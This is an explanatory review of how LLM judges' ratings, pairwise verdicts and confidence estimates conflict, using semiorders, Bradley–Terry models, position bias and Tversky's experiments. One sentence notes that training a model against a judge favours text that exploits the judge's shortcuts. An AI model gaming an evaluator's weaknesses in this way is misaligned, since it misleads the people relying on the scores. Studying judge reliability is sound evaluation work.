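# Consistency of AI models' confidence ratings and pairwise judgments under threshold effects

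## Ratings, pairwise judgments and what consistency means

Researchers and developers routinely ask large language models to score essays, choose the better of two answers, or estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. A model that rates or compares items is called a *judge*, and the items are often the outputs of other models. A judge's answers are not always consistent with each other. Suppose a judge rates three summaries of a news article on a scale from 1 to 5, and gives A a 4, B a 4 and C a 3. When it is then shown the summaries two at a time and asked which is better, it picks C over A, A over B, and C over B. Each set of answers makes sense by itself, and the comparisons give the order C, A, B, but no single ordering produces both the ratings and the comparisons. A person who has to report the best summary would get A or B from the ratings and C from the comparisons.

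Such conflicts are common in tests. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models rate answers on a five-point scale and compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons conflicted on 23 percent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28 percent for GPT-4o, two 2024 models. This strict count includes pairs with equal ratings but a clear winner in the comparison, which a coarse scale will produce even when the judge does nothing odd.

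### Three kinds of judgment

A *rating* is a score for one item on its own, on a fixed scale. For ratings, Wang and colleagues prompt the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a number from 1 to 5. A *pairwise judgment* is a verdict on which of two items is better, more likely or preferred. In their pairwise prompt, the judge can choose either answer or declare a tie. A pairwise question without the tie option is a *forced choice*. *Confidence* is a model's probability that an answer is right, and the answer can be a historical date or the judge's own verdict on two essays.

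*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier work by three ways of reading a model's confidence. The simplest is to ask the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The second uses the probabilities that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a confidence of 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the confidence is 0.6, as in the worked example in *Generalization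 of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Sampling takes more calls to the model but doesn't need token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. In one method from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model starts to write its confidence as "0." and its confidence is then calculated as an average over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their token probabilities. Each digit counts as the middle of its range (0.85 for 8), so a model split evenly between 8 and 9 has a confidence of 0.90.

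These ways of measuring confidence are not interchangeable, and even a single one can give very different results. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed only the text before each answer. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt the model had been given when it wrote the answer. A figure for "the model's confidence" therefore means little without knowing how it was measured.

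The most visible use of these judgments is probably ranking models, where a judge compares answers from competing systems and the share of wins becomes a score. Judges also produce training data. Wang and colleagues used ratings to pick a better and a worse answer to each of 5,000 questions, then trained models to favour the better one, a method known as direct preference optimization. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B won 20.9 percent of comparisons when trained on pairs from five-point ratings and 24.2 percent when trained on pairs from finer, probability-weighted ratings. Correcting for answer length shrinks the gain from 3.2 points to 1.4, so the choice of rating method had a modest effect on the trained model.

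Confidence is mainly useful for deciding when to defer to a person. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares methods on the open model Qwen3-32B and reports a case in which rejecting the least confident 28.1 percent of examples raises accuracy on the rest to at least 98 percent. Some researchers instead want to describe what a model prefers, where there is no right answer. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) presented 60,000 choices between gambles to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 against an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They tested whether a utility function, which assigns one number to each gamble, could describe the choices. It mostly could, and the exceptions all came from versions tuned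 for chat or instructions.

### Latent scores, ties and transitivity

Utility is one example of a *latent score*, the unobserved value that an item is assumed to have for the judge. Under this assumption, ratings and pairwise judgments are both imperfect measurements of the same score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. It infers a latent quality from a judge's ratings and measures how much the estimates vary with the wording of the prompt, before any comparison with human raters.

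A judge that followed its latent scores exactly would obey *transitivity*, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The smallest set of items that can violate this rule is a *triad*, which is three items with a judgment for each pair. The verdicts above on summaries A, B and C (C over A, A over B, C over B) form a transitive triad. If the last verdict were B over C, the triad would be a *strict cycle*, in which every summary loses to another. If it were a tie, the triad would be a *mixed violation*, because C beats A and A beats B, yet C and B tie. In an *intransitive tie*, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. This arises easily if the judge has a *threshold*, the minimum difference needed to change its judgment.

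A *tie* can mean that the judge said neither item was better, or that the evaluator recorded a tie because the verdict changed when the two items swapped places, as Wang and colleagues do in their baseline. The swap guards against *position bias*, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between one half and the first option's share of wins. The bias was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Many of the ties recorded for Qwen may therefore reflect the order of the answers in the prompt rather than their similar quality.

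### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges do not always give the same verdict on the same pair, so the standard way to connect latent scores with comparisons works with chances. In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the chance that item i beats item j depends only on the difference of their latent scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score i − score j)))

If A's score is one unit higher than B's, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73 percent. If B's score is also one unit higher than C's, A's is two units higher than C's, and A should beat C 88 percent of the time. The win probabilities for two pairs in a triad therefore determine the third. Analysts usually start with the observed wins and find the scores that make them most likely. Thurstone's older model, from 1927, has the same structure in its simplest form but uses the normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic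 curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves differ by less than 0.01.

Under either model, the item with the higher score is always more likely to win. Both models therefore imply weak stochastic transitivity, which Song and colleagues test. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Neither model can represent a lasting cycle. If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A in ten out of ten trials for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either item winning in every pair, even though the judge made the same choice every time.

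### The money pump

Economists and philosophers regard intransitive choices as a fault partly because they seem to lose people money. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book, opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 each time to exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The usual objection is that someone who foresaw all the offers would stop after the first exchange. The book answers with a different sequence. The dean first offers to settle on A at once for a small fee. If the professor declines, the dean offers B, and after another refusal, C. A professor who declines everything keeps A for free. But the professor would take C over A at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first step is therefore a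 choice between paying for A and ending up with B, and the professor pays because A is still preferable to B after the small fee.

The classic money pump argument applies only to strict preferences, because someone indifferent between two contracts has no reason to pay to exchange them. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the argument therefore doesn't cover intransitivities without a cycle, such as intransitive ties. Baumann (2022) disputes the argument's conclusion, holding in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. For a judge of summaries, a cycle causes a more mundane problem, because the winner of a knockout among three summaries that form a cycle is whichever one sits out the first round.

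### Consistency and accuracy

People use "consistent" for at least three properties of a judge (giving the same answer twice, transitivity, and coherence), and none of them is the same as accuracy.

The easiest kind of consistency to obtain is giving the same answer twice. Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026 with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, set to zero. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but also the largest position bias of all 21 judges. The two are compatible because a judge that always picks the option shown first repeats itself perfectly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that repeatability depends partly on settings. At a temperature of 0.7, the temperature itself accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeated scores,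 depending on the judge. There was only one essay set out of four on which the best judge came closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other. The audit describes the judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction", so running the same judge more times makes its estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Transitivity is a property of a set of verdicts, so *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures contradictions on one pair separately from contradictions across a set of answers. A judge that always picks the first option shows why both measures are needed. If the pairs are presented as A–B, B–C and A–C, its verdicts are transitive, but if the last pair is presented as C–A, they form a cycle. If every pair is presented in both orders and each changed verdict is recorded as a tie, all the texts tie, which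 is transitive but gives no information about them. A judge that always prefers the longer text gives the same verdict when a pair is repeated or reversed and never produces a cycle, but it is wrong whenever the shorter text is better.

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability. A model that gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.5 is incoherent, and would accept a pair of bets that together lose money whether or not the statement is true. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent even if the statement is false. *Calibration* compares confidence with results. If a model is calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives at 0.8 are right.

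Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an outside standard, and the available standards have flaws. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts in two ways, one that preserved the quality being judged and one that changed it. Judges that scored 0.945 on keeping their verdict when the quality stayed the same scored only 0.319 on changing it when they should. A method that used only surface form matched 67 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons, so agreement with people is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

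Ties complicate the figures further. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label in 84.9 percent of cases, but its Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. They attributed the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But κ is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so their estimate would give a κ of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. More likely, the 84.9 percent leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while κ includes them. If so, much of the apparent drop in agreement comes from pairs that either the human raters or the judge, but not both, called a tie.

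## How thresholds produce intransitive ties and cycles

A judge with ordered latent scores can still give verdicts that no single ordering fits, because small differences may not register. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) retells the standard example, which comes from the American mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last, from one cube up to five. The drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first cup to the final one. If indifference were transitive, the 400 consecutive ties would make those two cups equally good.

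### Luce's semiorder

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built this limit into the theory of preference. The idea had forerunners, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) traces it to Wiener in 1915 and Armstrong in 1939. In its simplest version the threshold is the same for every pair:

A beats B if and only if score A − score B > threshold

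All other pairs tie. Luce's name for a set of verdicts that follows this rule is a *semiorder*.

Suppose three summaries have latent scores of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.4 for C, and the threshold is 1. A and B differ by 0.7, so they tie, and so do B and C. But C is 1.4 above A, so C beats A. The ties are therefore intransitive, even though the judge made no error and its latent scores rank the summaries consistently.

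A constant threshold cannot produce anything worse than this. The proof takes two lines:

1. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, each lead is larger than the threshold, so X leads Z by more than twice the threshold and beats it.
2. In a strict cycle Z would beat X, and in a mixed violation X and Z would tie, so neither can happen.

Winning is therefore transitive in a semiorder, but a semiorder can violate the property that *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls negative transitivity. In the example, C does not beat B and B does not beat A, yet C beats A.

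A semiorder also rules out two patterns among four items. In the first, A beats B and C beats D, but A and B each tie with both C and D. A's lead over B and C's lead over D add up to more than twice the threshold. A's lead over D and C's lead over B have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds the threshold, and that pair cannot tie. In the second pattern, A beats B and B beats C, but D ties with all three. A leads C by more than twice the threshold, so D cannot be within one threshold of both A and C.

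Scott and Suppes proved the converse in 1958. If wins are transitive in a finite set of verdicts and neither pattern occurs, some set of scores with a constant threshold reproduces every verdict. An evaluator can therefore check for a constant threshold without knowing the scores, but checking triads is not enough, because a semiorder allows every triad within either four-item pattern.

### When the threshold varies

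Real thresholds are rarely constant. *Grounding a pragmatic theory of vagueness on experimental data* (van Rooij and Kochari, 2019) applies Weber's law to words such as "tall". Under this law, people tell two sizes apart by their ratio, so the threshold grows with the size. The possible patterns of verdicts are still the same as with a constant threshold. If A beats B only when it is more than 10 percent larger, then the logarithm of A must exceed the logarithm of B by more than log 1.1. The threshold is therefore constant on the logarithmic scale, and the verdicts form a semiorder.

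The threshold can also depend on the item. A judge may have a precise view of most summaries but only a vague one of a summary full of unfamiliar terms. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* describes a model for this case, the interval order, in which each item has a lower and an upper value. One item beats another if its lower value is above the other's upper value. An item the judge views vaguely has a wide interval, so it can tie with A, B and C even when A beats B and B beats C. This makes one of the two forbidden patterns possible. Wins remain transitive, because A's lower value is above B's interval, which is above C's upper value.

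Mixed violations become possible once the threshold varies from pair to pair. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) distinguishes the smallest difference that people sometimes notice from the smallest that they notice reliably. Suppose these thresholds are 0.5 and 1.2, and the latent scores are 0 for A, 0.55 for B and 1.1 for C. All three differences fall between the thresholds, so the judge may notice that C is better than B and B is better than A, yet miss the larger difference between C and A. This can happen only if the larger threshold is more than twice the smaller, since otherwise two noticed differences would add up to one that the judge cannot miss.

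Even here a strict cycle is impossible, because every win goes to the item with the higher score and scores can't keep rising around a cycle. For a strict cycle to occur, something other than the latent score has to decide at least one of the pairs.

### A second attribute that decides close pairs

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes one way this can happen, a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Someone using this rule chooses by the main attribute when the difference is larger than a threshold, and by a second attribute otherwise. In Tversky's example, an employer prefers the more intelligent of two job applicants but knows that IQ scores are imprecise, and so hires the more experienced one when the scores are within 3 points.

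A rule for settling ties can turn the intransitive ties among the three summaries above into a cycle. Suppose the latent scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 measure how well A, B and C cover the article, the threshold is still 1, and A is the shortest summary and C the longest. When the difference in coverage is below the threshold, the judge picks the shorter summary. A and B differ by only 0.7, so A beats B, and B beats C for the same reason. A and C differ by 1.4, so coverage decides and C beats A. Without the rule, the same judge would give two ties and a win for C over A.

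Whether a cycle appears depends on the direction of that rule. If the judge preferred the longer summary in close pairs, it would rank them C, B, A, which is both transitive and correct. If it tossed a coin, a cycle would appear only when A beat B and B beat C, or one time in four. A tie-breaker reliably produces cycles when it favors the option that is worse on the main attribute. A preference for brevity does this with summaries, because better coverage usually takes more words.

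Random error doesn't remove such a cycle. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give a version of the rule with noise, in which the chance that X is noticeably better than Y on an attribute is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(score X − score Y − threshold)))

A larger α means less noise. With one attribute and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a scaling factor. If α is 5 and brevity settles every pair that coverage leaves open, A beats B in 82 percent of trials, B beats C in 82 percent, and C beats A in 88 percent. If the judge compared each pair once, its three choices would form this cycle 59 percent of the time. Repeating the comparisons would make the cycle clearer.

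### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used five gambles to test the rule on people. The gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and the first two are the pair quoted above from Song and colleagues' test of Llama models. The card for each gamble gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in the odds easy to ignore. Tversky expected people to choose the gamble with the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, and the one with the better odds when comparing the two extremes.

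Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the two options in every pair 20 times and could not call a tie. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five. One participant took the higher payoff in 75 to 85 percent of the choices between neighbours, but in only 15 percent of the choices between the extremes. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

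In a second experiment, participants chose between college applicants whose profiles showed intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky used a preliminary session to estimate how large a difference in intellectual ability had to be before it decided a participant's choice. He then built new profiles with some differences below that threshold and others above it. For the 15 participants who passed the screening, 31 percent of triads were intransitive. Weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20 percent and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30 percent.

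These experiments show that the pattern can occur in selected people with carefully chosen items, but they don't show that it is common. Changing only the spacing of the items made a large difference. When Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session, 13 met his criterion for circular choices with the original gambles, but only 6 did with wider gaps between the odds.

He also doubted that such choices are irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good result, unless someone designs the options to take advantage of it, as he had done. He gave the example of a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and accepts one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. At $2,593, the buyer may decide that the extras together are not worth $504 and prefer the original car. Training a model to win a judge's comparisons may come close to designing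 such options, since training favours any text that exploits the judge's shortcuts.

### Are people's choices really intransitive?

Later researchers questioned whether Tversky's data show intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom. Two thirds of the time, the professor chooses A over B, and the same is true for B over C and C over A. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though the professor ranks the places by distance each day and each day's ranking is transitive. Language models may do something similar, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings predict their forced choices better than one.

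Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. If every choice comes from some transitive ordering, even one that changes from trial to trial, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so they pass. The choices of the noisy judge that preferred brevity give 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.12 = 1.52, so they fail. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as the test's 5 percent error rate would produce by chance.

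The participant described above, who took the higher payoff in only 15 percent of choices between the extremes, shows how the two analyses can disagree. For the first, third and fifth gambles, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. This is above the limit, but with 20 independent choices per pair its standard error is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance. With so few choices, a modest real violation could also go undetected, though a gross one, like the brevity judge's 1.52, would be much harder to miss.

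Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, similarly criticize Tversky's analysis for not allowing participants to have different true orders of preference. In four further studies, Birnbaum (2010) found very few people with the intransitive pattern that a variant of the lexicographic semiorder predicts. Most participants combined attributes, so that two changes too small to matter separately could together reverse a choice, which a strict lexicographic rule does not allow.

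These findings do not count against Luce's simpler threshold. Regenwetter and colleagues (2010) point out in a companion paper that respondents cannot express indifference in a forced choice, so an intransitive tie never appears in the data. Someone who can tell A from C but guesses between A and B and between B and C would pass the test, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 is exactly 1. The evidence on people counts against systematic tie-breakers but does not show how often people fail to notice differences.

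### Thresholds on several attributes

Cycles can also arise without a strict order of priority. Tversky also studied a more general model, in which a person compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. He proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure guarantees transitivity only if every advantage is proportional to the difference it came from. A threshold breaks this proportionality because it turns small differences into zero.

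*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) cites a proposition by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about the violations of transitivity that thresholds can cause. With a threshold on a single attribute, only intransitive ties arise. With two attributes, mixed violations are also possible if the thresholds are equal after weighting, and strict cycles are possible as well if the thresholds are unequal.

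An example with two equally weighted attributes shows how a mixed violation can become a cycle. A scores 0 for accuracy and 1.6 for clarity, B scores 0.9 and 0.4, and C scores 1.8 and 0. The judge ignores any difference smaller than that attribute's threshold and adds up the remaining differences. The accuracy threshold stays at 1.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in clarity | Clarity threshold 1 | Clarity threshold 0.3 |
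|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −0.9 | +1.2 | A wins | A wins |
| B against C | −0.9 | +0.4 | tie | B wins |
| C against A | +1.8 | −1.6 | C wins | C wins |

With both thresholds at 1, C beats A and A beats B, but B and C tie. If the judge becomes more sensitive to clarity, B beats C instead of tying, which creates a cycle. The full totals are 1.8 for C, 1.6 for A and 1.3 for B, so the judge gets the two closer pairs right and the pair with the largest difference wrong.

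Ratings avoid this problem if the judge forms a total for each item before comparing them, because comparisons between totals are always transitive. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to form totals when they see options one at a time, and to compare attribute by attribute when the attributes are shown side by side. If language models behave similarly, ratings and pairwise judgments would conflict even without noise. This is a conjecture, since his evidence concerned people.

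### Position bias as a threshold

Position bias can create a threshold in a judge that otherwise detects every difference. The following derivation uses only the definitions above, not a published source. Suppose the judge must name a winner and the item shown first gets a bonus *b*, so the second item wins only if its latent score is higher by more than *b*. The evaluator shows X and Y in both orders and records a tie if the winner changes.

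To win both times, X has to win from second place, which requires

score X − score Y > b

An item that wins when shown second also wins when shown first, so this condition is enough. The same reasoning applies to Y. In all other cases the first-shown item wins both times, so the verdict flips and the evaluator records a tie. This is Luce's rule with *b* as the threshold. A bias toward the second position leads to the same result.

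With a bonus of 1 and latent scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, asking in both orders gives the intransitive tie from the start of this section, in which A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A. Asking only once can give a cycle. A beats B if A comes first, and B beats C if B comes first, despite their lower scores. C beats A in either position because it leads by more than the bonus. An evaluator who lists the summaries from worst to best and always shows the earlier one first gets this cycle every time. With a random order for each pair, the chance of a cycle is one in four. Two of the other three combinations give a transitive but wrong ranking, so the order can still distort the results when there is no cycle.

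If the judge can also declare a tie, and does so whenever the score difference, including the bonus, is no larger than a threshold *t*, then X wins in both orders only if its score is higher by more than *t* + *b*. A count of ties alone can't separate the judge's limited discrimination from its position bias, but the verdicts from each order can, because they show whether the judge declared a tie or reversed its choice.

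Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that at least 38 percent of pairs flip when the order is swapped, assuming the judge always names a winner and gives the same verdict whenever the prompt is the same. Under those assumptions, a pair with a stable verdict contributes one win to each position, while a reversed pair contributes both wins to the same position. Only reversed pairs can therefore move the first option's share of wins away from one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a bias of 0.004, the minimum is below 1 percent.

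This simple model assumes the same bonus for every pair. If the bonus is larger for some pairs, for example those with long texts, mixed violations can also occur. The bias still cannot produce a strict cycle among verdicts that hold in both orders, as long as it favours the same position in both orders of a pair, because every recorded win then goes to the item with the higher latent score. Such a cycle must have another cause, like a second attribute or noise. This is consistent with tests of language-model judges, in which most violations are intransitive ties.

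### Fixed cut-offs on a rating scale

A rating scale also hides small differences, but it can produce different ties from a pairwise comparison. Suppose three essays have latent values of 3.4, 3.6 and 4.4, and the judge rounds to the nearest whole number. Their ratings are 3, 4 and 4, so the second and third essays tie. A judge that compares the same values with a threshold of 0.5 instead ties the first two essays, which are 0.2 apart, and prefers the third to the second, which are 0.8 apart.

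Neither procedure is faulty. Two ratings differ when a cut-off, here 3.5, lies between the essays' latent values, while a pairwise comparison depends on the distance between those values. Ties between ratings are always transitive, because two essays that each have the same rating as a third also have the same rating as each other. But essays with latent values of 3.49 and 3.51 get different ratings, while essays with values of 3.51 and 4.49 get the same one.

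How often the ratings and the comparison conflict depends on the distance between the essays' latent values. If latent values are spread evenly over the scale, the probability that two essays less than one point apart get different ratings equals the distance between them. The comparison always ties essays 0.2 apart, so it conflicts with the ratings in the 20 percent of cases where the ratings differ. It always separates essays 0.8 apart, so it conflicts with the ratings in the 20 percent of cases where they match. Conflicts are most likely, at about 50 percent, when the distance is close to the comparison threshold.

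A finer scale removes only some of these conflicts. With ratings to two decimal places, the evaluator would rarely give equal ratings to a pair that the comparison separates, but it would give different ratings to nearly every pair that the comparison ties. To make the ratings and comparisons agree, the evaluator would have to treat ratings within 0.5 of each other as ties, which turns the ratings into a semiorder and brings back intransitive ties.

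People show a similar mismatch between words that involve a cut-off and explicit comparisons. Van Rooij and Kochari showed 24 participants an object next to three others and asked them to accept or reject sentences such as "The grey box is big" and "The grey box is bigger than the orange ones". When the object was no larger than the largest of the others, participants accepted the plain adjective in 37 percent of trials and the comparative in none. They accepted both forms at least 96 percent of the time when the difference was as small as 12 to 11, which gives little support to some philosophers' view that people use words like "tall" properly only if there is a clear gap between the tall and the rest. The idea is sounder as advice for rating scales, because a cut-off does no harm if no item lies close to it.

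### Are intransitive ties errors?

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Joseph Halpern (2018) argues that intransitive reports do not imply intransitive perception. He imagines a robot that measures sugar in coffee in steps of ten grains, so that 0 to 9 grains give a reading of 0, 10 to 19 give a reading of 1, and so on. If the readings were exact and the robot reported whether two readings were equal, its ties would be transitive, and it would distinguish 9 grains from 10.

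Halpern then makes the sensor slightly unreliable, with errors of up to 4 grains. Two cups with the same amount of sugar can now give readings one step apart, so a sensible robot reports a difference only if the readings are at least two steps apart. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give readings of 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports the first two as equally sweet and the last two as equally sweet, but the third as sweeter than the first. The readings themselves are in perfect order, and the intransitivity comes from the robot's caution in reporting. (Halpern writes that cups at least 18 grains apart always count as different. By his own bounds the figure should be 28, because a cup with 6 grains can give a reading of 1 and one with 24 grains a reading of 2.)

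On this account, an intransitive tie can be a reasonable response to an imprecise measurement. A judge that avoided such ties by reporting every difference in its readings would often report differences that don't exist. But the order that Halpern preserves ranks tastings, each by a particular robot in a particular state. The same cup may give a different reading the next time, so the order does not rank the cups themselves. Someone who wants to know which of two summaries is better needs an order of summaries, and Halpern's argument does not guarantee that a judge has one.

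Evaluators who put models into tiers assume that ties are transitive. Luce's coffee example shows how this assumption fails. If every tie places two cups in the same tier, all 401 cups end up in one tier. Luce describes transitive indifference as the usual assumption in utility theory, where it lets economists sort options into classes of equal value. Halpern himself acknowledges a strong intuition in favour of transitivity and notes that standard models of knowledge in game theory depend on it.

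Much of the disagreement is about what a tie means. If a judge says that A and B are *equally good*, and that B and C are too, it contradicts itself by preferring C to A, because equality is transitive. If it says only that it cannot find a difference within each pair, it can prefer C to A without contradiction. A prompt that offers "tie" as an option without explaining it allows both readings. Neither reading fits a tie recorded after a reversal, since the judge named a winner each time.

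Ties of the weaker kind also carry information about the order. If C beats A by more than a constant threshold and B is within that threshold of both, then B's latent score must lie strictly between theirs. In the example with scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the two ties and one win are enough to recover the full order C, B, A. An evaluator who discards the triad as inconsistent, or merges B with its neighbours, loses that order.

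## Asking for ratings and prices, and checking them against comparisons

An evaluator who asks a model for ratings has to decide how many points the scale should have, whether to describe what each point means, and whether to keep only the score the model writes or also the probabilities it gave to the other scores. These decisions determine where the cut-offs between ratings fall. Some conflict with pairwise comparisons is unavoidable, but the amount depends heavily on these decisions.

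### The number of points and what they mean

A coarse rating scale forces ties. If a judge uses all five points equally often, two answers picked at random get the same rating one time in five. If the judge also names a winner in every comparison, at least 20 percent of pairs are conflicts under the strict count used by Wang and colleagues. With 100 points used equally often, that minimum falls to 1 percent. A real judge may use the points less evenly. If it gives only multiples of ten, it is using a ten-point scale even when the prompt offers 100 points.

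Adding points to the scale also doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. If its score for the same essay varies between 71 and 76 from one run to the next, a three-point lead over another essay is weak evidence of higher quality.

The rating prompt in *TrustJudge* doesn't explain what separates a 3 from a 4, so the judge has to choose the cut-offs itself and may choose different ones for different questions. Descriptions of the points on the scale, usually called anchors, address this. An anchor such as "3: reports the main event but omits its cause" sets a cut-off and lets a reader check whether a summary deserved its 3. It doesn't affect the comparison, where the judge may still prefer one of two summaries that both omit the cause. Wang and colleagues did not test anchors, so their results apply to scales without them.

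### One score or the whole distribution

When a judge writes "4", it has also given some probability to the other scores. Suppose it gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The likeliest score is 4 in both cases, so the answers tie. The means are

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

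and the first answer is clearly ahead. Wang and colleagues prove the general point, that two distributions can have the same likeliest score but different means.

The mean loses information too. An answer that is sure to get a 4 has the same mean as one with even chances of a 3 and a 5, although an evaluator might want a person to review the second. Taking a mean also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful if the anchors describe a small flaw at one step and a serious one at the other.

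How much the mean adds depends on when the evaluator reads the probabilities. If the judge writes an explanation first, the explanation has often already determined the score, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. The probabilities then describe the judge's uncertainty given that explanation, and a second explanation might have led to another score. Averaging the scores from several complete runs also captures this variation. It doesn't require token probabilities, and services that provide these often list only the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues collected the top 20, which is more than enough for five scores but can leave out most of a 100-point scale.

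### Normalising the probabilities

A judge can also give some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as a word or a bracket. G-Eval, a method from 2023, multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results without correcting for this. If a tenth of the probability in the first example went to other tokens, leaving 0.54 on 4 and 0.36 on 5, the sum would be 3.96 instead of 4.4. Dividing by the total probability of the scores, 0.9, restores 4.4.

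Wang and colleagues normalise with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Applied to the logarithms of the probabilities, a softmax does exactly the division just described. They write that they convert the probabilities to logits, the raw values a model produces before its own softmax, which would also be correct. But their printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves. On a five-point scale, this gives every score a weight of at least 1, including scores to which the judge assigns zero probability. The two means in the example become 3.29 and 3.13, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16.

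The printed formula can even reverse the order of two answers. An answer with a 0.52 probability of getting a 5 and a 0.48 probability of getting a 3 has a mean of 4.04, slightly above an answer that is certain to get a 4. The formula gives them scores of 3.22 and 3.26, so the second answer ranks higher.

It is unclear which version produced the published results. Wang and colleagues report that the softmax raised the average entropy of the scores, a measure of their spread, from 0.57 to 1.57 for Llama-3.1-8B on the five-point scale. This rise suggests the faulty version, because proper normalisation should barely change the spread if nearly all the probability is already on the five scores, as it is in the example they print. But the rise could also come from how the entropy was calculated. The calculation covers six rounds of scoring, and the entropies with softmax are almost the same on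 the five-, ten- and 100-point scales, at 1.57 to 1.69. If the entropy is that of the six scores each answer received, it would approach the maximum of 1.79 because means with many decimals rarely repeat.

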